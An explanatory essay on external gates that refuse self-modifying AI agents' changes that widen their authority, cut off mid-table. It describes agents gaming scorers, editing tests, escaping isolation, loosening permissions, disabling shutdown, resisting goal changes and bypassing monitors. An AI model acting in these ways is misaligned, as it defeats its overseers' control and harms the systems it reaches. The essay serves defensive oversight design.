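# Automatic refusal of changes that widen a self-modifying system's authority

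## What the gate is for and the ideas it rests on

A self-modifying system is an AI system that can change the code, instructions, memory, tools or rules that govern its later behaviour. In much of the work published in 2026, the language model stays fixed and the system rewrites its harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions, memory, tools and a control loop. Many of these changes are trivial, such as adding a note on how to run a project's tests. Others would let the system do something it could not do before, such as reach a new server, read a password or spend more money.

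The gate is a program that checks each proposed change to a self-modifying system before the change takes effect. It accepts the change, refuses it or forwards it to a person, and the system cannot alter the gate. Having a person read every change would be slow and would take as much attention for trivial changes as for dangerous ones. In automatic refusal, the gate rejects a change that would let the system do more than a person has permitted, without anyone having to look at it first.

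### The proposal loop

An agent is a model running inside a harness. A self-modifying agent works in a loop. The agent attempts some tasks, the model reads the records of those runs and drafts a change to its own harness, software tests the changed version, and the change is kept or discarded. Until that decision, the change is only a proposal and has no effect.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, built the whole loop around a fixed model. Their evaluation software runs the agent on tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, and groups the failures by cause. The same model, working under its current harness, then writes several small edits, each aimed at one cause and each with a record of what it might break. Every edited harness goes through two sets of tasks: a held-in set, whose failures the model has read about, and a held-out set, whose runs it never sees.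 Let Δ_in and Δ_ho be the change in the number of tasks passed on each set. The software keeps an edit only if

Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_ho ≥ 0 and max(Δ_in, Δ_ho) > 0.

An edit that gains ten tasks on one set but loses one on the other therefore fails. The software merges the surviving edits into the next harness and logs the rest. One surviving edit for the model MiniMax M2.5 tells the agent to stop repeating itself and assess its progress after 50 tool messages. Across three models and three benchmarks, the final harness beat the initial one on both sets every time. The largest rise was in GLM-5's pass rate on AppWorld, a benchmark of jobs that span several applications, which went from 44.4% to 85.0%. But the held-out tasks also decided which edits survived, so the held-out gains probably overstate the method's benefit a little.

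Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, gave the model much more freedom. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, started from a 49-line harness and edited the program that was running it, so each edit also changed how it would make the next one. Each new version had to leave everything outside the harness unchanged, change something besides the model's notes, stay within a limit on new lines, and complete one run with a mock model in place of the real one. The loop did not compare the new version's scores with the old version's. After five rounds, the harness scored about 5 points above the 49-line original on held-out tasks from five benchmarks, roughly level with Codex, which engineers had built by hand. The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna went through the same loop and ended 9.23 points below its starting point, mainly because it kept cutting the conversation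 history that its harness retained, until users' requests were lost.

People can also approve each change themselves. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?*, had the coding agent Claude Code review 30 of its own sessions and propose improvements to its harness, none of which took effect without human approval. It produced 125 proposals, about four a session. The researchers tried a dozen changes on later tasks. In seven trials, the targeted problem came up often enough to judge the change. Two changes fixed the problem, one reduced it and four made no difference. People who approve such proposals by hand therefore have many to read, some of doubtful use.

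The automatic tests in these loops measure whether a change helps, or only whether it runs, but not what the changed system would be free to do. Zhang and colleagues count permission policies as part of a harness, but their acceptance rule uses only pass counts, so an edit that passed two more tasks by loosening a permission would satisfy it. In their experiments, the model could edit only declared configuration points, which limited the danger, and they acknowledge that higher-stakes changes would need stronger gates than a pass rate. Xu warns that an agent may remove safety restrictions written into its harness. He kept his own safeguards in parts that the agent could not modify and advises anyone who deploys such a system to do the same.

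Some systems go further and rewrite the component that writes the proposals. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey, gives the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example and adds that such systems need strict isolation, or the loop can break itself. Another survey, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), notes that a change to the proposal mechanism can alter which later changes become possible. The second point matters more for a gate, because an edit to the proposer can have this effect even when it touches no permission.

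### Competence, affordance and authority

A gate has to distinguish between several meanings of "more capable". *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses three terms. Competence is what the agent can infer or plan. Affordance is what its harness lets it attempt, for example by including a file tool or a deployment tool. Authority is what the surrounding system lets it bring about on the user's behalf. Any of these can change without the others changing.

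One of the changes that worked in Treude and Baltes' study is an example of increased competence. SymPy, a mathematics library, has its own test runner, and pytest, the usual Python one, was not installed. Claude Code had proposed a short file naming the right runner. All five sessions without the file tried pytest first, and none of the five sessions with it did. The agent had the same model and tools in both conditions, and the file only gave it a fact about the repository.

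In Xu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol's affordances changed when it wrote itself a tool for viewing images. Its weights were frozen and its sandbox stayed the same. The model could already access image files from its command line, but the tool let it see them.

Authority is easiest to see when a system lacks it. Claude Code proposed a configuration file that would run checks before each commit (a saved set of changes to a repository). It had worked out the change and had tools for writing files, but its permission system blocked the change, and Treude and Baltes wrote the file themselves. If someone had relaxed that one permission setting, the agent's authority would have grown without any other change to the agent.

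A task can also come to need more authority when the agent itself has not changed. Zhang and Zhang give the example of an agent that finishes editing and testing, then moves on to pushing its work to a shared server. The push affects a remote machine, even though the model, the harness and the list of tools are exactly the same as before. They insist that neither the task's need nor an improvement in the agent's skill is enough to justify wider authority.

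Authority is wider than permission. A permission is an action that the rules explicitly allow. Authority covers everything the system can bring about by using its permissions, including by combining them or acting through others. For example, if an agent is allowed to write to a script that another machine runs every night, it has some authority over that machine, even though none of its permissions cover that machine.

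### Least privilege, complete mediation and the reference monitor

The problem of keeping a program within its permissions is much older than language models. Around 1970, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it set up a panel to work out how. The panel worried mainly about a user with a legitimate account who wrote programs to seize control of the machine from within (Anderson, 1972, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*). Locked doors and protected telephone lines don't stop such a user. An AI agent is in a similar position because someone deliberately put it inside the system and it runs its own code.

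The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any program, data or device against a list of those the user or program is allowed to make. Anderson set three requirements for an implementation: it must be tamper-proof, it must run on every reference, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it meets the other two.

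The HIS 635, a commercial system of the day with the operating system GCOS III, failed on these terms. The hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but that check stopped during most of the work the operating system did for a program. Anderson observed that if the operating system counted as the monitor in those moments, the monitor ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. The same mistake is possible in agent harnesses, for instance where a helper service holds its own credentials and does whatever the agent requests.

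*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, describes two more principles behind the gate. Least privilege means that every program and every user works with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or an error. Complete mediation means that every access to every object passes a check. For an agent, the relevant accesses are its protected effects, the outcomes that must have approval, such as a file write, a payment or a network request. Mediation is complete when none of them can occur without passing the check. If a system saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, it must discard that result once the underlying authority changes. Systems with stable permissions can almost ignore this requirement, but remembered results go stale quickly in a system that keeps proposing changes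 to itself.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and applied these principles to agents, acknowledging that none of the principles is new. They argue for checking each tool call instead of granting one broad credential at the start. The user who makes a request, the model that picks the action and the software that holds the credential may all be separate, and the model may have picked the action because of something it read in an email, so a valid credential proves very little about that particular call. They also list enforcement at run time among the main gaps still open, so each deployment has to establish complete mediation for itself.

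### Why a gate and a monitor

The monitor is a program in an agent's surroundings that checks each action when the agent carries it out. The gate checks changes to the agent, and it is needed even when the monitor is good.

Suppose an agent is allowed to reach one server and proposes adding another to its list. The agent hasn't sent a request yet, so the monitor has nothing to check. If the change takes effect, the monitor will allow requests to the new server even though it is working correctly, because it relies on a list the agent has edited. A gate without a monitor is no better. It can keep the agent from changing the list, but it can't stop the agent from contacting the other server anyway.

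Saltzer and Schroeder used separate terms for the ability to change an authorisation and the ability to use one. Under what they call hierarchical control, another authorisation controls the record of each authorisation. A gate applies that arrangement to an agent. At the top is a grant, a record in which a person states what the system may do and under what conditions. The grant has a ceiling, which is the most authority it can ever give, and the agent may hold less at any given time. In Zhang and Zhang's model, only a new grant from the user can replace the ceiling, however well the agent has performed.

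The gate is urgently needed in 2026 because agents now edit their own harnesses, and there is evidence that agents act outside their permissions in real systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of its models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were operating under reduced safeguards and communicated through unauthorised channels. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a hack that lasted several days and was coordinated by the agents on a shared message board. They investigated for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates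 AI models, and spent only six days in total at OpenAI.

Those agents broke limits while they were running. A gate that handles only proposals to change limits would not have stopped the July intrusion, which called for isolation and checks on actions. But the incident undercuts the assumption that an agent will stay inside a limit just because it is written down. That is a reason to keep the limit, and the program that guards it, where the agent cannot reach them.

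### A coding agent and five proposals

Consider a coding agent that looks after one software repository. It downloads libraries from a package registry, a server that distributes them, and calls a paid service. The person who issued its grant set the agent's current permissions below the most the grant could ever allow.

| | Permitted now | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The repository | The repository |
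| Writing | The source folder | The source folder and the test folder |
| Network | One package registry | One package registry |
| Paid calls | 100 a day | 150 a day |

The row for writing has a gap because the owner keeps the test folder closed to the agent's edits for now, but accepts that the agent may some day have good reason to write there. An agent that can edit the tests can make a failing test pass by weakening it.

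Over some weeks the agent submits five proposals:

- (A) It gives up network access, since it now has local copies of the libraries it uses.
- (B) It gains the right to write to the test folder, where it has found an outdated test.
- (C) It raises its allowance to 200 paid calls a day, in order to try more candidate repairs.
- (D) It gives up network access and in exchange gains the right to read a stored credential, a key that opens some other service.
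- (E) It installs a new test runner. The runner declares exactly the same permissions as the old one, and it also sends reports to a remote server.

Proposal E resembles a case in Zhang and Zhang in which an agent swaps a local test runner for one that reports to a remote service. Any of the five proposals might raise the agent's score on its tasks, and the acceptance rule in *Self-Harness* would then keep the change, as long as performance did not drop on either set of tasks. The gate uses other information: the grant, the permissions in force, the text of the change and the permissions it declares. It also receives the agent's reasons, but only in the agent's own words.

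## How a proposal is checked, and why the checker sits outside the system

Each of the coding agent's five proposals goes through the same steps at the gate, and leaving out any step would create a different weakness. The agent submits the change in a fixed format. The gate checks that the change touches nothing protected, works out whether it would widen the agent's authority and runs further tests. It then reaches a verdict, records it and applies the change if it passed.

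### From submission to activation

The fixed format lets the gate check a change before it is made. If an agent edits its own files directly, the change has already been made by the time anyone checks it. If the agent describes the change in prose, the gate can't determine exactly what will change. In *HarnessX* (2026), a system for assembling and evolving harnesses, every edit that goes into use carries a manifest, a structured description of the change, and identifies the version to restore if the edit goes wrong. But a manifest is still the agent's own account. For proposal E, the test runner that sends reports to a remote server, the manifest could list the permissions correctly and leave out the reports. The gate therefore has to compare the manifest with the change itself.

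The gate then checks whether the change affects anything the agent must never control. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* includes the permission boundaries, the grading software and the audit logs in this category. Without this check, an agent can remove a later test instead of passing it, even if it intends no harm. The survey cites work in which a few poisoned training tasks led a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules into its harness. On later, harmless tasks, those rules switched off security checks such as verifying encrypted web connections.

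The gate next classifies the change to the system's authority as widening, narrowing or incomparable. Under the survey's rule, a modified harness may never have broader access to files, networks or other programs than the version it came from. Without this step, a change can pass every quality test and still add authority. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) likewise recommends that creating a capability never confer authority.

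*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) gives an example that would trigger both checks. An agent edits a test so that it accepts incomplete output, gives a new tool write access, and then disables the approval that governed the tool. No single edit shows the full loss of control. Classification would catch the second edit, and the check on protected parts would catch the third. The first is harder to catch because editing a test is ordinary work unless the grant closes the test folder, as the coding agent's grant does for now.

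A change that adds no authority can still make the system worse, so the gate also needs to test behaviour. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), a program outside the agent tested each proposed edit by replaying earlier cases, and rejected 383 edits based on the results. Of these, 211 (55%) had improved results on the failure they targeted but damaged protected behaviour. A gate that tested only the targeted failure would have accepted all 211. Each validation round checked at most two protected cases, so the program probably missed other conflicts.

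These tests must run in a sandbox, after the checks on protected parts and authority, because testing a change means running it, and a forbidden change could otherwise do damage during the test. Even well-run tests can miss slow decline. The gate in *HarnessX* rejected any edit that broke even one task the agent had solved before. On one benchmark, five edits of the same type passed in a row and the sixth brought a drop of 14.0%, although none of the edits had violated the rule.

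The gate accepts, refuses or forwards each proposal. If a test crashes or the gate can't classify a change, the safe default is to refuse, because the system then keeps only the authority it already had. If the default were to accept, an agent could get a change through by making it too confusing to classify.

Every verdict should go in a record that the agent can't write to. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) recommends numbering each version of the policy and logging which version is in force at each step of an agent's work, so that a reviewer can later reproduce a decision under the same rules. Without this log, a reviewer who finds a strange network request can't tell whether a rule allowed it or the monitor failed. Refusals are also worth keeping, and *HarnessX* archives them with the reasons.

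The gate must activate exactly the version that it checked. Otherwise, the agent could alter the files after the verdict, and the gate would activate a version it had never checked. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, shows whether the two versions match. Keeping the old version is also sensible, although *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* warns that a rollback covers only the effects its recovery mechanism was built for. For example, restoring an earlier harness doesn't recover money that the newer one spent.

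### A format that cannot express a forbidden change

Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, puts most of the protection into the format of the proposal. He built Antahkarana, a runtime (the software that agents run on). Its monitor, the "control ring", takes an action's category and a score for how novel or risky the action is, and returns one of four verdicts: allow, notify, soft block or hard block. When the ring allows an action, it issues a signed, single-use token for that action only. The components that act on the outside world require this token for every action.

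The system can propose changes to the ring's policy by submitting a diff, a list of differences between the old policy and the new one. The diff format has terms for policy rules, such as a threshold or a blocked category, but none for the tests applied to proposals, the clamps that keep thresholds from loosening, or the verifier. The system therefore cannot write a proposal to switch off the verifier.

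Soni's runtime also rejects out-of-scope proposals before any human sees them. This check is needed even if the format doesn't allow such proposals, because each proposal reaches the gate as data from a program that may be faulty or compromised, and that data may not fit the format.

A proposal in the right format goes through a fixed, versioned series of tests that the system can't modify. One test runs the proposed policy on 500 texts, 432 of which are attacks that try to slip instructions to the model. Another checks that the new policy misses fewer dangerous actions than the old one without raising more false alarms. The proposal must also include a forecast of its effect. The gate replays past decisions under the new policy and closes the proposal if the result doesn't match the forecast. Soni requires the forecast on the grounds that a proposer that doesn't understand its own change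 shouldn't be trusted to make it.

The gate uses a mechanical comparison to determine whether a change tightens or loosens the policy, regardless of how the proposer labeled it. A tightening change may take effect automatically if it passes the tests, but a person must always merge a loosening change. For every adopted change, the record links the supporting evidence to the test report, the person or rule that approved the change, and the policy version behind each later decision.

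In Soni's demonstration, the system had evidence of near misses and proposed to lower its notification threshold from 0.80 to 0.59. The change passed every test and took effect without human involvement. The lower threshold is stricter because the ring sends a notice whenever an action's risk score is at or above the threshold. Every action that triggered a notice before still does, and actions that score at least 0.59 but below 0.80 now trigger one too. Moving the threshold back up would let those actions pass without notice again, so that change would need human involvement.

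Raising a number can widen or narrow the system's authority, depending on the field. Raising a notification threshold widens what the system may do unnoticed, while raising the number of approvals that a payment needs narrows what it may do. The gate therefore has to account for what each field means. The argument also assumes that the scores don't change. If the component that produces them began to score the same risky action 0.50 instead of 0.70, the new threshold would miss it. That component is learned, and Soni's formal checks don't cover it.

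If only narrowing changes pass automatically, the system can't recover from excessive caution by itself. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) describes a controller with the same one-way rule, which can't relax a control once it has tightened it and needs an operator to do so. Similarly, once the coding agent has given up network access under proposal A, it can't restore that access by itself when a library needs an update.

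The narrow format also limits what the system can improve. A later release of Antahkarana lets the system change its own capability as well as its thresholds, so Soni added another gate with five rules. The gate adopts a change only if it strictly improves verified correctness and the improvement survives adversarial testing. It does not rely on the model's stated confidence or on stale tests, keeps each change reversible in one step, and prevents the system from editing the criteria. Soni tested his own runtime, and he acknowledges that he has shown containment for the specification but hasn't verified the improver's full implementation.

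### Files that must stay identical

The self-improving research agent in *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) has much more freedom. Ganesan divides its software into a kernel and a genome. The agent may change anything in the genome, which holds its prompts, tools, skills, accumulated lessons and even its procedure for writing proposals. The kernel holds whatever would let the agent change its own grade, including the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the budget and the gate.

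A model called the meta agent reads the records of recent runs and proposes one edit, with a manifest that gives the evidence, the cause of the problem and the failures it expects to fix. The kernel first rejects the edit unless it changes only genome files, changes no more than 12 of them, and leaves every file the kernel owns identical to the original, byte for byte. The kernel then grades the edited agent on held-in and held-out tasks. It refuses the edit if the score on either set falls by more than 0.03 or if the cost exceeds 1.5 times that of the current version.

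When an edit produces a gain of more than 0.3, the kernel holds it for human review instead of counting it as a success. This anomaly threshold makes sense because such a large gain may mean that the agent has found a flaw in the test. In Ganesan's research tasks, agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times. One agent had to build the smallest possible network that adds numbers. Within two and a half minutes, it cut the scorer's parameter count to one by rewriting four other parameters as constants, which the scorer didn't include.

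Soni's gate closes a proposal if its forecast is wrong. Ganesan's gate instead compares the manifest's predictions with the results task by task, and the system then uses a meta agent less often if its predictions keep failing.

A restricted proposal format excludes any change it has no term for, so the designer doesn't have to foresee every forbidden change. But it also excludes nearly every useful one. Of the coding agent's five proposals, a format for policy rules could express A, which gives up network access, and C, which raises a number. It couldn't express the new test runner in E or the short file about SymPy's tests that helped Claude Code in Treude and Baltes' study.

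The format's protection can also fail if the program that reads it has a bug. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. The designer meant the interface to accept only moves, but a bug lets the agent type a command that replaces its goal with one that is always satisfied.

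Comparing files byte by byte allows much wider changes, and the comparison is simple enough to trust because it needs no judgement about what an edit means. But it protects only the files on a list. If the gate takes a setting from an unlisted file, an agent can change the gate's behaviour without altering any protected file. The comparison also doesn't show what the permitted edits do. Ganesan's system relies on sandboxes that have no network access by default and never contain the kernel's code or credentials, so a rewritten tool can reach no more than the old one could. The checks he lists do not compare the old and new permissions.

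There is little evidence that either method works in practice. Soni reports that his system never produced an out-of-scope proposal when a red team fed it hostile evidence. Ganesan's gate checked only one self-written edit. The edit scored 0.944 on the held-in tasks, against 0.927 for the current version, but was rejected because it cost 2.02 times as much, so the trial did not test the rule on protected files. For most harnesses, it seems best to combine the methods, using a narrow format for changes to permissions and a byte comparison around the gate for everything else.

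### Why the limit is not left to the system's own goals

A system whose goals included keeping its limits would build them into every later version of itself, and a gate might be unnecessary. Theorists have worked out when an idealised agent would do this.

Everitt and colleagues study agents that maximise a utility function, a rule that gives a score to every course of events. At each step the agent picks an action in the world and also picks the policy, or the utility function, that it will have at the next step. The value Q of an action is the utility expected now plus the value V of what follows, discounted by a factor γ. Let u_t be the utility function that the agent has now, u_{t+1} the one it will have next, π the policy it has now and π_{t+1} the one it will have next. The paper compares three ways to calculate Q:

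- Hedonistic: Q = E[u_{t+1} + γV(π)]
- Ignorant: Q = E[u_t + γV(π)]
- Realistic: Q = E[u_t + γV(π_{t+1})]

The hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever goals it will have then. It does best by adopting a utility function that gives everything the maximum score, as the chess agent did, and this removes any constraint in the old function. The ignorant agent judges by its current goals but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions. It therefore rates harmless and ruinous modifications the same, and may damage itself by accident.

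Only the realistic agent keeps its goals. It judges outcomes by its current utility function and foresees that the modified policy will make the later choices. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts chooses actions as good as the first policy's, measured by the original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain won't alter its utility function. The newer proof also covers agents that break ties at random.

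An agent keeps a constraint if its utility function already gives the constraint enough weight and if it correctly predicts what a modification will do. It has no such reason to keep a constraint that only lowers its expected utility. For example, designers often make a learning agent try unpromising actions now and then, so that it doesn't settle too early on a wrong picture of the world. This usually lowers expected utility, and Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. Similarly, an agent whose utility counted only finished repairs might remove a cap on paid calls. A realistic agent will also resist its designers' attempts to change its utility function, even if they got it wrong.

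One remedy is to write the limit into the utility function. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tried this with a button that shuts the agent down. They wanted an agent that shuts down when the button is pressed, neither prevents nor causes a press, and builds only successors that also shut down when it is pressed. Let U_N be the utility of normal work and U_S a utility function that rewards shutting down. The agent has a reason to keep people from pressing the button if U_S gives too little utility compared with U_N, and a reason to get it pressed if U_S gives too much.

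A method called utility indifference balances the two. For a first action a, the agent's utility is U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

The agent then expects the same utility in both cases and has no incentive to change the chance of a press. But the term f also compensates the agent for disabling its own shutdown mechanism. Suppose it is writing control software for construction machinery. With a working stop command, the project is worth 100 in normal operation and 0 after a press. Without one, it is worth 100.01 in normal operation, because the agent saves a little time, and −1,000 after a press, because the machines keep running. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives 0 + (100 − 0) = 100 with the stop command and −1,000 + (100.01 + 1,000) = 100.01 without it, so it leaves the command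 out. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain and however great the loss.

Telling the agent to preserve the shutdown button above all else doesn't work either, since it might then use vast resources to check repeatedly that it can still shut down. The paper concludes that the problem remains open.

Today's language-model agents don't maximise an explicit utility function, so these theorems don't predict what a coding agent will do to its harness. Agents can still damage themselves by accident, as GPT-5.6 Luna did in Xu's experiment. The theory matters here mainly because it assumes the designer can write the agent's goals exactly, which nobody can do in practice, and even then the limit may not survive. An instruction in a prompt that the agent can edit is a much weaker safeguard.

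Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, apply the same reasoning to the gate. If an agent can loosen or delete a gate that gets in its way, the gate is one more thing for the agent to optimise. They suggest placing the gate in a fixed runtime monitor, an external approval system or hardware, or requiring it to pass its own test whenever it changes.

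### Ways around an external gate

Soares and colleagues would not be satisfied with a gate. They think it unwise to build a system that has an incentive to resist its creators and is only prevented from doing so, because an agent smarter than its designers may find a way past limits they thought were secure. They would rather build a system that never has a reason to resist. The objection is fair, because moving the gate outside the system protects only the gate. It doesn't guarantee that everything the system does passes through the gate, or that the people who run the gate will use it well.

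The gate can't stop effects that bypass the monitor, such as a request sent through a helper program. An agent can also corrupt the information that the gate relies on. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their result. Their realistic chess agent won't rewrite its goal, but the proof doesn't rule out the agent rewriting the chess program to report victories. Soni's runtime uses near misses as evidence for tightening the policy, so anyone who can fake them could push the system into blocking useful work without proposing a forbidden change.

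The other route is through the maintainers. An agent whose goals differ from those its programmers intended has a reason to mislead them, and Soares and colleagues argue that penalising deception only gives it a reason to look for forms of influence that the penalty doesn't cover. Ganesan's agents correctly told him that a checking program he had supplied crashed because he had left placeholders unfilled, and that two files in a benchmark were identical. These reports were useful, but a maintainer who repairs a checker on an agent's advice gives the agent some say over the checker, and a false report would reach the maintainer in the same way.

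Wang and colleagues worry instead that a system could respect every limit on its actions while its edits to itself make it harder to correct. On a small synthetic classification task, they gave the same corrective training to two learners, one that had stopped at a fixed optimisation budget and one that had continued past it. The first gained 0.0050 in accuracy and the second 0.0044. The spread around each figure is more than five times the difference between them, so the experiment illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it. It is still reasonable to add their proposed test to a gate, which would then refuse any edit that leaves the system less responsive to correction than a set minimum.

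### Who may update the gate

Gates contain mistakes, and those mistakes are permanent unless somebody can fix them. Two programs in Ganesan's kernel skipped the first 16 runs, so the lessons from those runs did not reach the agent's memory until he repaired the fault. The power to change a gate has to lie with people, and they have to make changes through a channel that the system's own proposals cannot use.

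Ganesan, who works alone, made such changes himself on three occasions, when he wrote new search strategies into the kernel by hand. He reports these as his own changes and not as the system's self-improvement. Claude also helped him write the harness, and the agents that the harness controls are Claude models too. He describes no harm from this arrangement, but it makes the gate less independent of the system, because a model that helps write a gate has some influence over it even if the agents can't change the finished files. Someone other than the model should read that code before it is used.

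*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference model for companies that run many agents, requires more approval to loosen a policy than to tighten it. A policy engineer drafts any change that makes a policy more permissive, and both the intent architect and the policy auditor must sign it. Either of those two can make a policy more restrictive at once and notify the others afterwards, because refusing by default creates no new security risk. The same rule suits the gate itself. An update that would let the gate accept more would need two signatures, while one that would make it accept less would take effect immediately.

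When an update turns out to be faulty, the maintainers publish the old content again under a new version number and revoke the permissions issued under the faulty version. They don't restore the old version under its original number because the system rejects any version numbered below a set minimum. Lowering the minimum would be quicker, but it would also readmit everything they had revoked in the meantime.

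Soni holds the maintainers to the system's own procedures. Their actions pass through the control ring, which logs them in the same format as a model's. They must also write a new feature's acceptance tests before the feature itself, and each release must pass all the earlier tests. Applied to the gate, these rules would keep a maintainer from fitting the tests to a finished update, and would catch an update that made the gate accept a change the old tests required it to refuse.

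## Deciding by rule whether a change widens authority

The gate needs an exact definition of "more authority" to classify a proposal without a person's judgement. Zhang and Zhang start from protected effects, such as a write to one file or a request to one server. Each effect has a type and the specific resources it touches. An agent's authority is the set of effects the monitor allows it to cause.

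Let P be that set before a change and P′ the set after it. If P′ ⊆ P, meaning that every effect in P′ is also in P, the change narrows authority or leaves it the same. If P′ contains all of P and more, the change widens authority. If each set contains an effect that the other lacks, the change is incomparable. The size of the sets doesn't matter, because an agent that trades access to a thousand public web pages for access to one password has a smaller set but can do something it couldn't do before. Zhang and Zhang therefore restrict incomparable changes like widening ones, and allow only changes with P′ ⊆ P to go through freely.

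### Comparing grants field by field

A gate can't list every effect, because even one folder allows for endlessly many file names. Zhang and Zhang describe authority with a short record instead:

L = (g, p, R, E, τ)

Here g is the goal, p the phase of the task (testing or deployment, for example), R the set of resources, E the set of effect types, and τ a budget, the number of protected actions that the agent may take. A record L′ is no wider than L, written L′ ≤ L, if this holds in every field:

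g′ is g or part of it, p′ is p or part of it, R′ ⊆ R, E′ ⊆ E and τ′ ≤ τ.

A single larger field breaks the relation, however much the other fields shrink.

The meet of two records, written L₁ ⊓ L₂, is the part they share. It consists of the overlap of their goals, phases, resources and effect types, and the smaller of their two budgets. Suppose one record covers reading and writing in the source and test folders, with a budget of 100 actions. Another has the same goal and phase and covers reading in the test and documentation folders, with a budget of 40. Their meet covers reading in the test folder, with a budget of 40. Two goals written in ordinary prose have no obvious common part, so Zhang and Zhang assume that goals and phases come from a fixed list of tasks and sub-tasks.

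The record is too coarse for the coding agent from the first section. It permits every effect type in E on every resource in R, but the agent may read the whole repository and write only to the source folder. A record with both folders in R and both reading and writing in E would let the agent write to the test folder, which the owner has forbidden. The gate can avoid this by keeping a separate set of resources for each effect type, as the agent's permissions table does with its rows for reading, writing, network access and paid calls. The order and the meet then apply to each row as before.

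### The clamp and the non-amplification theorem

The ceiling B is also a set of effects. Zhang and Zhang let an agent give up authority at any time. An increase or an incomparable change must first meet the conditions for it in the grant. In every case the monitor then applies a clamp:

P_new = P_proposed ∩ B

The active authority is whatever the proposal and the ceiling have in common. When the gate works with records instead of sets, the clamp is the meet of the two records. The agent cannot add an effect to P_new if the effect is missing from B.

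The monitor uses the result to judge actions. Let Req(a) be the effects that an action a requests, as verified by the monitor, and Eff(S, a) the effects it really produces when the system is in state S. The monitor allows the action only if Req(a) ⊆ P. Zhang and Zhang prove that every protected effect in a run then belongs to at least one ceiling that the user issued, no matter how often the system has modified itself. They call this non-amplification, and it rests on four assumptions:

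1. Every protected effect passes through the monitor.
2. No action produces more than it requests, so Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a).
3. All active authority, including any that the agent delegates, lies within a ceiling that the user issued.
4. The agent has no control over the monitor.

The proof is one line for each action:

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

The first step follows from the second assumption, the next from the monitor's own check, and the last from the clamp or the third assumption. The line holds for every protected effect because each one passes through a monitor that the agent can't alter.

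Each assumption is necessary. If a helper program can write files without going through the monitor, its writes never appear as actions and the proof doesn't apply to them. If a sub-agent receives credentials that exceed the ceiling, the monitor enforces a limit that is already too wide. If the agent can edit the monitor, it can raise B or delete the check.

Zhang and Zhang explain in more detail how the second assumption fails. A harness loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs its tests, which it is allowed to do, and directs the output to the new server. The monitor receives a request for a local test and approves it. Each repetition sends out more data, so the number of forbidden effects has no limit, even though the monitor applies its rule correctly every time. Proposal E, the test runner that sends reports to a remote server, exploits the same gap.

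The theorem limits which effects can occur, but an agent can still do a lot of damage with the effects its ceiling permits, for instance by filling the source folder with broken code. Zhang and Zhang also leave open how a person should choose the ceiling, B. Raising it weakens the guarantee but interrupts useful work less often. They offer the model as a formalisation and have not measured how it performs in a running system.

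A grant can also lapse while authority stays the same. Zhang and Zhang attach to each grant a list of the kinds of change that it survives. If the agent moves to a model from another provider and the list doesn't include that kind of change, the monitor suspends the grant, even if the permitted effects are identical. The user approved a particular agent, and comparing permissions can't show that a different one is now using the grant. A gate should therefore check this list as well as compare permissions.

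### Verdicts on proposals A to D

The gate can sort proposals with two comparisons. If P′ ⊆ P, the change passes the authority test and moves on to the other tests. If P′ contains anything outside B, the change exceeds the ceiling. The remaining proposals would add to the agent's current authority or replace part of it with new authority, but stay within the ceiling.

Proposal A removes network access. The network row goes from one package registry to nothing and the other rows stay the same, so P′ ⊆ P and the change narrows authority.

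Proposal B adds the test folder alongside the source folder in the row for writing. This is more than the agent has now and exactly what the ceiling allows. The clamp wouldn't remove anything, so checking the ceiling isn't enough to decide the case. The agent gets write access to the test folder only if it meets the grant's conditions for an increase or a person approves the change.

Proposal C raises the allowance from 100 paid calls a day to 200, which widens the system's authority and exceeds the ceiling of 150.

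Proposal D removes the agent's access to the registry and lets it read a stored credential. The old and new sets each contain an effect that the other lacks, so the change is incomparable. The ceiling also does not include the credential.

The table compares two rules for handling a proposal that exceeds the ceiling. One clamps the proposal to the ceiling, and the other refuses all of it. The clamped results assume that the agent has met any conditions for an increase.

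| Proposal | Compared with current permissions | Within the ceiling? | Result of clamping | Result of refusing whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Narrower | Yes | Network access ends | Network access ends |
| B | Wider | Yes | Test folder opens | Test folder opens if conditions are met |
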